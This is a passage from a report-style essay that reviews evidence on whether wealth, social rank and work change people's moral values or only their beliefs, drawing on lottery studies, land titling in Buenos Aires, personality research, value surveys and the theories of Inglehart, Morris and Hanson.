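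Some people are also much more easily disgusted than others. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how harshly they judge wrongs, so one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. This correlation is a more reliable finding than the effect of a foul smell, and it involves a trait that may last a lifetime.

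But sensitivity to disgust may not cause the harsh judgements. Landy and Goodwin point out that people who judge others severely may notice dirt and body odour more often, because these usually come from someone breaking a rule of hygiene. Political conservatism may also contribute to both the sensitivity and the harsh judgements. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling, not only disgust, make more extreme judgements. In 2025, psychologists still disagreed even about whether immoral acts cause physical disgust or whether people call them disgusting only as a figure of speech.

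Depression affects both how much people like things and what they expect. In *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, people found cues less pleasant if they were naturally depressed or if the experimenters had made them sad. Those who found the cues less pleasant were also more likely to interpret an ambiguous cue as a sign of punishment. A depressed man who stops seeing his friends may therefore enjoy their company less, expect them to reject him, or both. Learning what his friends think of him could correct only the expectation.

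The most useful evidence would come from following the same people through depression and recovery. Depression might weaken all of Marta's concerns equally, or some more than others. To find out which, a researcher should ask her how strongly she feels about music and about time with her children, and how much of that time she would give up for music.

Recovery usually involves learning, too. Someone who has therapy may discover that her friends like her, and someone who recovers with medication may start going to concerts again and find that she enjoys them. A good study would measure these beliefs as well as people's concerns, and would include people still waiting for treatment, because concerns can also change with time. If people came to care about different things after treatment while their relevant beliefs stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of a non-informational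 influence than any of the experiments with smells and drinks.

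## Wealth, rank and work: lotteries, field studies and assigned roles

Researchers can't make people rich for twenty years to see whether their values change, but lotteries, government decisions and court cases sometimes have a similar effect. When chance or an official decides who gets money, land or a particular job, the people who get it should start out much like the people who don't. Social scientists call this a natural experiment.

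Comparing rich people with poor people is much less informative than studying lottery winners. Suppose a town has 200 people. Half of them score 7 on a scale of concern for strangers, half score 3, and nobody's score ever changes. If 40 of the more caring people and 60 of the less caring people become rich, perhaps because ruthlessness pays, average concern will be 4.6 among the rich and 5.4 among the poor. It will wrongly look as if money makes people colder. If a lottery had instead made 50 people in each group rich, both averages would start at 5, and any gap that opened later would be an effect of winning.

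Character and earnings are related. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits. *The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings* (2024), which combines many earlier studies, reports that people who are conscientious, outgoing or open tend to earn more, while those who are agreeable or anxious tend to earn less. Schooling and family background can also affect both a person's income and what she cares about.

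A lottery deals with this problem, but it usually changes i as well as s, since a winner also learns what it is like not to worry about bills. So for each of these studies we have to ask what people might have learned, as well as whether the researchers measured a value.

### Money from lotteries

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to government redistribution, but their broader views about social inequality and public insurance hardly differed. Of the four general questions, only the one about whether people in high positions have special abilities came close to showing an effect, according to a passage by the researchers quoted on the economics site Econlib.

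In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) used a yearly British survey to compare the same people before and after a lottery win. They placed people on a scale from 1 (very strong Labour supporters) to 7 (very strong Conservative supporters). A win of at least £500 moved people about 0.13 points to the right, compared with a win of less than £100. Among people who hadn't favoured the Conservatives a year earlier, 13% of those without a win now favoured them, compared with nearly 18% of those who had won more than £500.

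Most of the wins were small. Only 541 reached £500, and the average was £223, an amount that hardly changes which tax policy would suit someone. If such a win moves people to the right, a good mood seems a more likely reason than self-interest. The researchers also didn't know how many tickets people had bought. Their method removes lasting differences between people, but it could give a wrong result if someone began to play more in the same year that her politics shifted for another reason. They did find that supporting the Conservatives in one year didn't predict a win in the next, which counts against this possibility.

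Powdthavee and Oswald don't need to assume that money changes what people care about. In their model, a voter wants whichever government maximizes

g × v(P) + (1 − g) × u(y(1 − t))

Here P is the amount of public services, y is her income and t is the tax rate. The weight g is how much she cares about public services relative to her own spending, and it stays fixed. When her income rises, a given tax rate costs her more pounds, but each pound matters less to her. If u is a logarithm, as in Omar's formula, the two effects cancel and a win wouldn't change her vote. If the worth of an extra pound falls more slowly than it does with a logarithm, she moves to the right.

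They also report that people whose household income rises are more likely to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. This view is closer to a value, although it is partly a belief about how much ordinary people have. But household income rises for many reasons besides luck, so this result lacks the main advantage of a lottery study.

*Pocketbook Politics*, a Swedish study by Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), is much larger and has a cleaner design. Most of the people surveyed had won a place on a television show, where they scratched a ticket worth $7,000 to $700,000 or one that paid a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. The lottery's rules fixed the chance of each prize, so the researchers could compare people who had qualified in the same year under the same rules. For another lottery, they compared big winners with non-winners of the same sex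 and age who had bought the same number of tickets. A government agency sent the survey in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the wins. The invitation did not mention lotteries, and 3,362 people answered.

Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. For each $100,000 won, opposition to these taxes rose by 0.044 standard deviations, about 4% of the typical spread of answers. This was the only statistically clear effect among the seven outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance.

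The researchers also worked out how much annual income the prizes would provide if spread over twenty years. This let them compare the effect of lottery money with the ordinary difference between people on higher and lower incomes. The figures are in standard deviations for each extra $10,000 a year:

| Attitude | Effect of lottery money | Ordinary difference by income |
|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on capital | 0.073 | 0.035 |
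| A smaller role for the state | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| Less redistribution | −0.002 | 0.062 |
| Further right politically | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Success comes from hard work | −0.047 | 0.042 |
| More lenient moral views | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The lottery figures could be wrong by about 0.05 in either direction, so most of the differences between the columns may be chance. But the gaps for redistribution and hard work are too large for chance to explain easily. Swedes with higher incomes are more opposed to redistribution and believe more strongly in hard work, yet winning money didn't change either view. Something else that goes with a high income, such as schooling, family or the experience of earning it, probably explains much of the difference between income groups.

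The pattern of effects also suggests self-interest. Someone who won $100,000 would pay about $343 more a year in capital income tax, but up to $803 a year in wealth tax if Sweden brought back its old one. Winners opposed the wealth tax more strongly than other people, while their opinion of the capital income tax didn't detectably change. They also seemed, if anything, keener on a six-hour working day, which people on the right usually dislike. Winners tend to work less, so a shorter day may appeal to them more.

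The measure of moral views matters more for this report's question than the results on taxes. Brännlund and colleagues combined seven questions about how justifiable various behaviours are, to test a theory that people start to excuse dubious pleasures once they can afford them. They found no sign of this. If effects grow in proportion to the prize, the results are compatible with a $400,000 prize making people more lenient by at most about 0.14 standard deviations. Spread over twenty years, that prize roughly equals the difference between a Swedish doctor's pay and a nurse's. Winners were also no more or less willing than others to cut foreign aid, which is about the closest the survey comes to Nadia's concern for distant strangers.

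But many winners had spent much of the money by 2016. After ten years, only about 20% of a prize showed up in official records of wealth. Recent winners seemed more opposed to capital taxes, although this trend may be chance. The researchers estimate that this opposition was more than twice as strong for someone who had just won. If people's moral views depend on their current wealth, winners' views could have changed after the win and changed back as the money ran out. The survey would then understate the effect on values, as it probably does for opinions about tax.

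Other lottery studies differ mainly in the size of the effect they find. HuffPost describes how Erik Peterson examined the voter records of 1,900 American winners. According to Brännlund and colleagues, he found a shift to the right only among people who hadn't previously registered with a party. Powdthavee and Oswald's estimate is unusually large. Their 0.13 points is about 0.09 standard deviations for a win of at least £500, while the Swedish estimate for left-right politics is 0.022 for $100,000, and may be zero. The two measures aren't identical, but it would be strange if a few hundred pounds had four times the effect of a hundred thousand dollars.

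Money also affects how much people give away. Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom, a political psychologist interviewed by the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes a Norwegian study that linked lottery wins to donations on tax records. Winners gave more, and people gave away about five times as large a share of a windfall as of their earnings. In Ethiopia, people who won a flat by lottery didn't clearly give more, perhaps because it's hard to give away part of a flat. Someone could give more after a win because they can afford to, without caring more about anybody, so the Norwegian result doesn't show whether the money changed winners' concern for others.

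### Titles to land

In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. They believed it belonged to the state, but it consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners. The provincial congress later passed a law to buy the land and transfer it to the families. Eight owners accepted the price, but five went to court. Families on some plots therefore received legal titles between 1989 and 1991, others received them in 1997 and 1998 after one court case ended, and families on other plots were still waiting in 2003.

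Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, used this as a natural experiment. The families couldn't have known in 1981 which owners would sue, and those with and without titles were similar in age, schooling, nationality and their parents' schooling. In 2003 the researchers surveyed 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. They also had a polling firm put the same questions to the general population of Buenos Aires:

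| Answer | No title | Title | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One can succeed without a large group's support | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| One can trust other people | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |

The differences are large, except on effort, where the gap could be due to chance. They stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for income, education and house size. The abstract of the published version, *The Formation of Beliefs*, describes the same pattern.

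But these questions mostly measure beliefs. Di Tella and colleagues themselves distinguish beliefs about how the economy or other people work from values, which are about how things ought to be. Whether effort is rewarded and whether strangers are trustworthy are questions of fact. The question about happiness is harder to classify. A woman who says that money is important may mean that poverty makes people miserable, or that she cares a great deal about having money.

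The families with titles may have learned something that their neighbours hadn't. They had seen the state keep a promise, while people on the other plots had watched strangers fight in court over the land under their homes. The two groups might reasonably draw different conclusions about trust. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization*, by the same economists, describes a clearer case of learning. People who saw a privatized water company's investments for themselves rated water privatization 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, although government propaganda against privatization could almost cancel this effect.

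Di Tella and colleagues also consider explanations in which people adopt beliefs that suit them. A property owner, for example, may feel better if she thinks that people succeed by their own efforts. Their data can't settle which explanation is right. People who had held titles for five or six years gave much the same answers as people who had held them for more than twelve. This is weak evidence against the idea that the beliefs came from slowly accumulating experience, since longer-held titles might then have had a larger effect. But people could also have learned quickly, and the groups were small.

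A property title is more than a sum of money. 3ie's *Property Rights for the Poor* notes that the titles led families to invest more in their housing and changed household structure and children's schooling, but had no effect on access to credit or earnings from work. Perhaps the main change was that nobody could evict them. This makes the study more relevant than a lottery study to Nadia, who was afraid of losing her home.

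Brännlund and colleagues asked lottery winners similar questions about trust, money and succeeding without a group, and found that winning had no effect on any of the three. So even if land titles changed beliefs in Buenos Aires, wealth in general may not. Security may change beliefs when money doesn't, or an extra $100,000 may mean less to a Swede than a safe home does to a squatter. People also learn much more about how the world treats those like them from a dispute over their family's home than from winning a lottery.

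### Rank and treatment of other people

A lottery can make someone rich without raising her social position. Paul Piff and colleagues claimed in 2012 that people of higher social class behave less ethically. According to Globes, they found this in how people drove and negotiated, in their agreement with statements about greed and in whether they took sweets meant for children. One explanation is that people with little money depend more on each other, so they have to notice what others feel and stay on good terms. A rich person can pay for help, so being disliked does her less harm.

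For the test with the sweets, Piff's team altered people's sense of rank by asking them to compare themselves with people at the top or bottom of society. This avoids the problem that ruthless people may be more likely to become rich. But feeling superior for a few minutes is more like the brief moods that psychologists create with films and smells than like a lifetime of high status. Taking an extra sweet also doesn't necessarily mean that someone has come to care less about children.

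In a field experiment published in 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop chose expensive and cheap homes at random, delivered envelopes addressed to somebody else, and recorded which households passed them on. The residents didn't know they were being studied. Richer households were substantially more likely to pass the envelopes on. This counts against the claim that rich people are generally less considerate, but wealth wasn't randomly assigned, so the result doesn't show that wealth caused the difference. A poor household may also have less time to deal with a stranger's post, even if it cares just as much.

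A large meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* found that people of higher class were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively, in line with the envelope results (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*). Ben-Nun Bloom describes the difference as tiny, and much smaller than the differences between people of the same class. It was almost the same whether researchers measured class by people's actual resources or by where they felt they stood, which is some evidence against the idea that feeling superior matters more than having money.

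Another recent study, with more than 80,000 people in 76 countries, also found that better-off people reported more giving and volunteering. The exception was people who had lacked food or shelter, who reported helping strangers and volunteering more than others did, but gave less money. Someone who looked only at donations would conclude that they cared less. Ben-Nun Bloom adds that the link between class and giving was stronger when the giving was public and almost disappeared when it was private, which suggests that some richer people give partly to be admired.

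These comparisons have the same weakness as the invented town, whichever direction the difference runs. Guy Hochman, a psychologist also interviewed by Globes, suggests that slightly dishonest people may be more likely to get rich, although he has no evidence for it. He and colleagues in Denmark tried to avoid the problem by making some people feel short of resources. These people paid more attention to opportunities to cheat but didn't cheat more often than others.

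Piff has more recently argued that how people became rich also matters. According to the Greek site Dnews, he finds that people who made their own money feel less empathy for the poor than people born rich do, because they infer that anyone could have done the same. This difference would come from a belief about how easy it is to get ahead, which evidence about other people's chances might correct. It is another reason why lottery winners may differ from people who earned their wealth, since winners can hardly think that anyone could win by trying harder.

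### What happens after a pay rise

A pay rise often comes with higher rank and new work. In another meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Wendong Li and colleagues combined eleven studies that followed about 134,500 people for four to nineteen years. Each study recorded people's income and personality at least three times, so the researchers could check whether changes in a person's income came before or after changes in their personality, instead of just comparing high earners with low earners.

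According to CUHK Business School's *Your paycheque may change your personality, and vice versa*, people tended to become more conscientious and emotionally stable after their income rose, but less outgoing and agreeable. The influence seems to run in both directions, because people who became more conscientious and stable also went on to earn more. The University of Mainz, where one of the researchers works, says the study's method accounts for the different gaps between measurements in each dataset. Researchers can use it to show that one change tends to follow another, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a marriage or a promotion that affects both income and personality.

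Personality traits also differ from values. Someone can become less agreeable by arguing more often while caring as much as ever about the people she argues with. But the measured traits may be related to what people care about. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Li has said that people become less able to put themselves in other people's position as they earn more. The newspaper adds the example of a successful man who used to travel to work on crowded buses. He remembers it fondly because he was young, so he can't see why today's passengers complain.

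That man lacks information. He has forgotten what the buses were like, and a week of commuting would probably remind him. If he still didn't care about the passengers afterwards, his income would be a more plausible explanation. Li's account of the changes also involves learning. He suggests that people take a rise as a sign that their career is going well and their status is improving, so they stick to habits that have worked and explore less.

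The research concerns earned income, not windfalls, so it doesn't contradict the Swedish finding that lottery money did not change moral views. *Income moderates changes in big-five personality traits across eighteen years* (Oh, Ismail and Tong, 2023), an exploratory study of 4,234 American adults, also relates changes in personal income to changes in personality. Such long studies are better than brief experiments at detecting slow changes, but the pay rises were not randomly assigned.

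### Taking a side

Researchers can randomly assign roles more easily than salaries. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of people negotiated a settlement between a motorcyclist and the driver he was suing for hitting him. The researchers assigned each person a side and gave both sides the same case file. Compared with people representing the driver, those representing the motorcyclist thought a larger settlement was fair and predicted that a judge would award more, even though they could earn money by predicting accurately.

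In another version, people read the file before they learned which side they were on. The two sides' judgements were then closer together, and more pairs reached an agreement. People in both versions had read the same file and been given a side by the time they negotiated, so the only difference was whether they knew their side while reading. A role therefore seems to affect which facts people notice and how much weight they give them, more than it affects what they want from a given set of facts.

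That would favour the information-only premise, since a fully informed negotiator would have noticed everything in the file. But two people might both know exactly how fast the driver was going and how badly the motorcyclist was hurt, and still disagree about what a fair payment for the driver's carelessness would be. The experiment was also short, and it didn't test whether people who had represented the motorcyclist came to care more about injured people, or whether they still thought the same settlement was fair once they no longer had a side.

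Similar biases appear where people have more at stake. Di Tella and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football match between their universities. Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit two to three times as many fouls as their own, while Dartmouth students saw both teams commit the same number. Di Tella and colleagues also describe how negotiators over teachers' contracts choose which school districts count as comparable in ways that suit their own side. Strikes are more common where this bias is greater. In both cases, people disagreed about facts that better evidence could settle, such as the number of fouls.

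### Jobs and crops

Starting in the 1960s, the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler studied more than 3,000 employed American men, and interviewed several hundred of them again ten years later. Men who did complex work under loose supervision tended to value self-direction over obedience, for themselves and for their children. The follow-up suggested that complex work makes people's thinking more flexible and their outlook more self-directed, although men with such an outlook also moved into more complex jobs.

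Asking a father which qualities he most wants in his child is closer to measuring a value than asking him about taxes. But his answer may still reflect what he thinks will help the child. A factory worker whose foreman punishes initiative may conclude that obedience will help his son keep a job. To rule this out, a researcher could ask him which quality he would want in a child who was sure to have a good career with or without it.

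Kohn and Schooler had to use statistics to separate the effect of the job from the reasons a man had taken it. Thomas Talhelm and Xiawei Dong (2024) found a case in which people hadn't chosen where they worked. In the decades after the 1949 revolution, the Chinese government assigned people to state farms. Two of these farms are in the same northern region, but one grows mainly rice and the other mainly wheat. Growing rice in flooded fields takes more labour than growing wheat, and rice farmers have to coordinate their irrigation and often exchange work. The theory is that this makes people more attentive to their ties with each other.

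The rice farmers were less individualistic in a drawing task that compares how large people draw themselves and their friends. They also favoured friends over strangers more strongly and were more likely to group objects by how they relate to each other. Of the three measures, favouring friends is the closest to a value. It also resembles Nadia's loyalty to her neighbours, which weakened once she could manage without them.

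The farmers had plenty of opportunity to learn, though. Someone who has exchanged work with her neighbours for thirty years knows which of them return favours. She may value loyalty only as a way to get the harvest in, in which case she would give it up if she moved somewhere machines did the work. The researchers also compared only two farms, so however many farmers they tested, an unusual manager or school on one farm might explain part of the difference.

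### Which influence has the best causal evidence

Wealth has better causal evidence than rank or work. Lotteries assigned large sums by chance to thousands of people, and Brännlund and colleagues chose in advance which outcomes to examine. But they mainly found that money changes people's opinions of the taxes they would have to pay. They found no change in moral views, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large lasting change unlikely, at least in Sweden.

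The evidence that work changes values is more suggestive but less secure. On the two Chinese farms, people who hadn't chosen their work differed in something close to a value after decades of doing it. Studying more farms, or following people who switched from one crop to the other, would make the comparison much stronger. The evidence on rank is the weakest, because researchers have mostly compared people who already differed in rank, or changed only how people felt about their rank for a few minutes.

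Nadia gained her savings, secure job and higher standing at the same time. Judging by the Swedish lottery winners, the savings alone would probably have changed her view of property taxes more than her concern for strangers. Her job may have mattered more, but to find out, researchers would need to assign jobs nearly at random to many people and record both what those people learned and what they came to care about.

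## Surveys and history: values as societies grow richer

Lottery winners were adults when their money arrived, and most of the people around them stayed as rich or poor as before. When a whole country grows richer, children grow up without hunger, among others who haven't known it either. If wealth changes values mainly in this way, lottery studies wouldn't detect it. Repeating the same survey questions in a country for decades could, although economic growth isn't assigned at random as lottery prizes are.

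### What people prize when they are short of it

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested in 1971, in *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, that prosperity was changing what western Europeans wanted most. His *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) sets out the theory as two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most pressing needs. Those who can't count on food and safety put these first, while those who can count on them care more about things like belonging, esteem and beauty. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic priorities mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood. If a country becomes rich, its values should therefore change slowly, as people who grew up secure replace people who didn't.

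To test this, researchers asked people which goals they thought most important. "Materialists" chose goals such as fighting rising prices and keeping order, and "post-materialists" chose goals such as free speech and more say in government.

The scarcity hypothesis could be true even if nobody's values change. Inglehart compares it to diminishing marginal utility, and says that virtually everyone wants freedom. Omar gives more when he is richer without caring more about others. Similarly, a hungry man might rank food prices above free speech even though he cares about both as much as he would if he were well fed.

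The socialisation hypothesis is harder to reconcile with fixed values. It implies that two equally secure women of fifty will have different priorities if one of them went hungry as a child. Their present needs are the same, so they can't explain the difference. But a difference in beliefs could, because the woman who went hungry may think hard times are more likely to return.

### Separating age from generation

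In a 1970 survey of six western European countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among people under 25, post-materialists were slightly more numerous. Either people become more materialist as they age, or the younger generation had different values and would keep them.

Suppose 25-year-olds score 60 on a scale of post-materialism in 1970, and 65-year-olds score 20. By 2010 the younger group is 65. If they now score 20, ageing explains the original gap. If they still score 60, the gap was a difference between generations. A recession might also lower everyone's score by 10 for a few years, so researchers need many surveys to avoid mistaking a temporary fall for an effect of age.

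Inglehart followed each generation in the six countries until 2006. High inflation temporarily made every generation more materialist, but most ended up slightly more post-materialist than they had started. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the early 1970s, but were slightly fewer by 2006. In the United States, a three to one majority of materialists became a two to one majority of post-materialists.

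These results could hide an effect of age. If ageing lowered everyone's score by 1 point a year while growing prosperity raised everyone's by 1 point, each generation's score would stay the same. Ageing should then also have produced large differences among people born after the war. But by 2006, those born between 1946 and 1985 gave much the same answers, so ageing probably explains little of the gap. Inglehart thinks the youngest Europeans stopped becoming more post-materialist because high youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state had stopped their lives from becoming more secure.

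Other researchers dispute that upbringing matters so much. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in people's youth had no significant effect on their later answers. Younger people were more post-materialist because they had more education, and the only economic conditions that affected people's answers were those at the time of the interview. Tormos, in *El cambio de valores intracohorte en Europa occidental*, finds that generations kept becoming more post-materialist as adults while Europe grew richer, which challenges the idea that values settle in early adulthood.

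Duch and Taylor's result could support the information-only premise, since education gives people information. But education also gives them different friends, better jobs and more confidence, so its effect isn't necessarily due to anything they learned.

### Whether countries become more alike

Inglehart expects other countries to change in the same direction if they become secure. When he wrote, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan, while post-materialists outnumbered materialists by 5 to 1 in Sweden. If development and education bring agreement, such differences should shrink as poorer countries catch up.

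Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tracked differences in values between countries using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took 40 questions asked in all seven rounds, scaled the answers from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average. They measured the spread of these averages by their standard deviation. If three countries move from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the spread doubles although the overall average stays at 0.5.

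The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions. It increased most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. For homosexuality it rose by 141%, and for obedience by 42%. Most of the growth came from rich Western countries giving more weight to individual freedom while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Jackson and Medvedev give some examples of pairs of countries:

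| Question | Countries | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 points, then 31 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20, then 0.30 |
| Responsibility is important in children | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 points, then 5 |

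Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. As their incomes grew by similar amounts, the two societies moved much closer together on responsibility but further apart on homosexuality, although both became more accepting of it.

The countries in the survey changed from round to round, which could have created a false trend. But Jackson and Medvedev found the same pattern in a fixed set of 33 countries, whose values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s. The gap didn't clearly grow again in the 2010s. Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, and geographic closeness now predicts similar values better than it used to. So values seem to have converged within regions while diverging worldwide.

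This is strong evidence against the prediction that the world's values have been converging since 1981, at least on these 40 questions, but weaker evidence against eventual agreement. Suppose one country's acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 between 1980 and 2020, and another's does the same between 2000 and 2040. The gap grows to 0.2 by 2000, stays there until 2020 and is gone by 2040. Surveys that ended in 2000 would show only divergence. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, also fits the idea that countries are moving in one direction from different positions.

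Robin Hanson gives another reason to expect convergence later. In *World Value Drift*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests that elites around the world are probably much closer to the rich Western trend than other people are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. Jackson and Medvedev mention a finding that more educated people around the world are culturally more similar to Americans. If education makes people more similar, this could be because they learn the same facts, or because schools and universities also pass on a Western outlook.

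### When knowledge, wealth and institutions change together

Suppose that every decade, a country's average income and average schooling each rise by one step, and approval of divorce rises by 3 points. Income might account for all 3 points, schooling might, or each might account for half. The country's history fits all three explanations equally well, and data from a hundred more countries that developed the same way wouldn't show which is right.

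Countries don't develop in exactly the same way, but income, schooling, medicine, pensions and the law usually change together. Inglehart thinks the important factor is how secure people feel, which depends on the welfare state as well as income. A pension can change someone's state by making her less anxious, and she can also learn from it that the government keeps its promises.

Values may also affect wealth. *Cultures and Persons* describes a test by the political scientist Christian Welzel across 49 countries. He found that growing wealth and rising "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, each predicted the other. For some countries he estimated earlier values by projecting later trends backwards, which makes the order of events less certain.

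Places where wealth and values didn't change together are more informative. Jackson and Medvedev point out that growing wealth in the Middle East has not made people less religious. They suggest that countries such as Qatar may not have been rich for long enough, or that Islam may have become an important part of Arab identity after colonial rule. Either way, a country can grow much richer without quickly adopting the values that accompanied wealth in Sweden. Swedish lottery winners' moral views also didn't change. Together, these findings suggest that if national wealth does change moral values, it does so more through upbringing, institutions or other people than through a person's own wealth.

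### Energy and the values that survive

*Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), by the historian Ian Morris, covers a much longer period, about 20,000 years. Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy determines which values are common in it. Foragers, who hunt and gather, mostly dislike inequality but tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that run on fossil fuels favour equality again and tolerate even less violence than farmers.

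His explanation is a kind of natural selection. A farming kingdom whose people believe in rank can organise labour and raise armies, so it tends to outlast a neighbour whose people insist on equality. Morris writes that "each age gets the thought it needs" (quoted in Pitetti's 2017 review of the book). On this account, belief in hierarchy could become normal among farmers without anyone discovering an argument for it. Individual farmers needn't have changed their minds either, if societies with other values disappeared.

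Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, doubts that Morris has shown whether economies shape values or values shape economies. In Morris's comparison of countries today, the share of the economy outside farming accounts for only 24% of the variation in how secular their values are. Most of this relationship comes from a few countries with large farming sectors, which tend to have traditional values, while values vary widely among industrial countries. Industry may therefore help make secular values possible without being enough to produce them.

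Bisin also thinks values helped cause industrialisation. Hard work, an interest in innovation and a willingness to wait for returns may have helped England develop the institutions that industry needed, and those institutions then rewarded the same values. Morris has a better case for farming, because he traces its start to a warmer climate, which values could not have caused. But even in that case, villages with ranks and religions seem to have developed along with farming rather than as a later result of it.

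Another problem is that several sets of values may suit the same economy. Traffic runs well whether everyone drives on the left or on the right, so the need for safe roads doesn't determine the side. If values are like this, industrial societies could disagree indefinitely. Morris's theory implies that Asian countries will adopt what people now call Western values, because it treats these as industrial values. The comparison between Canada and Hong Kong gives that prediction only partial support so far.

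Morris's book includes replies by four commentators. The historian Jonathan Spence questions how well we can measure the values of the past, a particular problem with farmers, most of whom couldn't write. According to Bisin, the classicist Richard Seaford objects that a theory that treats values only as adaptations to the existing economy can't explain their role in overturning ruling classes. For example, peasants who rebel in the name of equality hold values that apparently served no purpose in their rulers' society.

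Morris takes Seaford and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to mean that elites deceived farmers for ten thousand years. He finds this implausible and thinks farmers accepted hierarchy out of common sense. Common sense explains why a peasant would respect her lord as a means to safety from bandits, but it less easily explains why she would honour rank for its own sake.

### A return to forager attitudes

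Hanson has argued since 2010 that modern values are mainly a return to those of foragers. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he says people behaved like farmers while farming required it, but wealth, health and peace have let them go back to attitudes that feel more natural. Foragers who felt safe became more playful, with more varied music and dance, and settled their problems by talking until they agreed. Hanson thinks modern elites do the same, except that trade, travel and education have led them to treat the whole world as their band.

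Hanson's explanation resembles the case of Nadia, who came to care about music and distant strangers once she was secure. He argues that equality spread because wealth weakened the competition that had held it back, whereas Morris argues that it helped industrial societies compete.

Hanson tested the idea by asking three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score whether each change moved towards forager or farmer ways. Excluding changes that were hard to classify, 89% of those in the last century moved towards forager ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

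The timing fits Hanson's theory, but the test is weak. The models both chose and scored the changes, and they may have picked up the idea of a return to forager values from writers who already hold it. The theory also conflicts with Morris's account of violence. If wealth simply let people return to forager attitudes, they should have become more tolerant of violence, but Morris says they became less tolerant. *Farmers, foragers, and us*, in *Discover*, made a more general criticism of Hanson's earlier work on the subject, calling his method relatively "thin" because he started from general truths and drew inferences from them.

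### An elite from 1700 with today's facts

In an October 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options. They also learn the facts discovered since then, but have no contact with anyone alive now. He thinks they would still behave quite differently from people today if they kept their values and changed only how they pursued them. He takes the difference to show how far values have changed since 1700.

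The experiment separates a change of values from a change of options, much as the formulas for Omar and Ruth do. But Hanson stipulates that the elites keep their values, so the experiment can't show that the new facts wouldn't change them. A defender of the information-only premise could say that they would. A better test of that premise would leave the group by itself for fifty years, without assuming that its values stay fixed, and see whether they came to resemble ours. Nobody can run that test, so both sides are guessing about its result.

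Hanson used to attribute much of the change in values to activists. He now doubts that this is enough, because some changes had few advocates. For example, hardly anyone campaigned for the switch from marrying young and building a life together to marrying after establishing oneself. He offers another explanation as a hypothesis. People copy those they admire, know little about their own motives, and tend to explain behaviour by character when circumstances are the real cause. So when circumstances lead elites to do more of something that looks virtuous, everyone, including the elites, may think the elites have come to care more about it, or have even discovered a moral truth. Others then copy them to be virtuous too.

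His main example is parenting. Suppose that greater wealth, smaller families and competition over education lead elite parents to spend 2 more hours a week with their children. If people treat this as a sign of virtue, and each increase inspires another half as large, the total increase is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 hours

Half of the change would then come from the misreading. A smaller initial change would produce a smaller total, so Hanson thinks the process may matter more in modern times, when circumstances have changed so much.

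But one reader commented under the post that people might copy elites simply because they want to be like them, which would explain both the spread of a behaviour and its direction without anyone misreading it as good character. The same reader thought that copying alone would produce only a fashion, and that people start to condemn those who don't follow the behaviour only once they misread it that way. Another reader had never noticed anyone in America treating late marriage as a virtue, and thought that women marry later because they no longer need a husband's money or protection.

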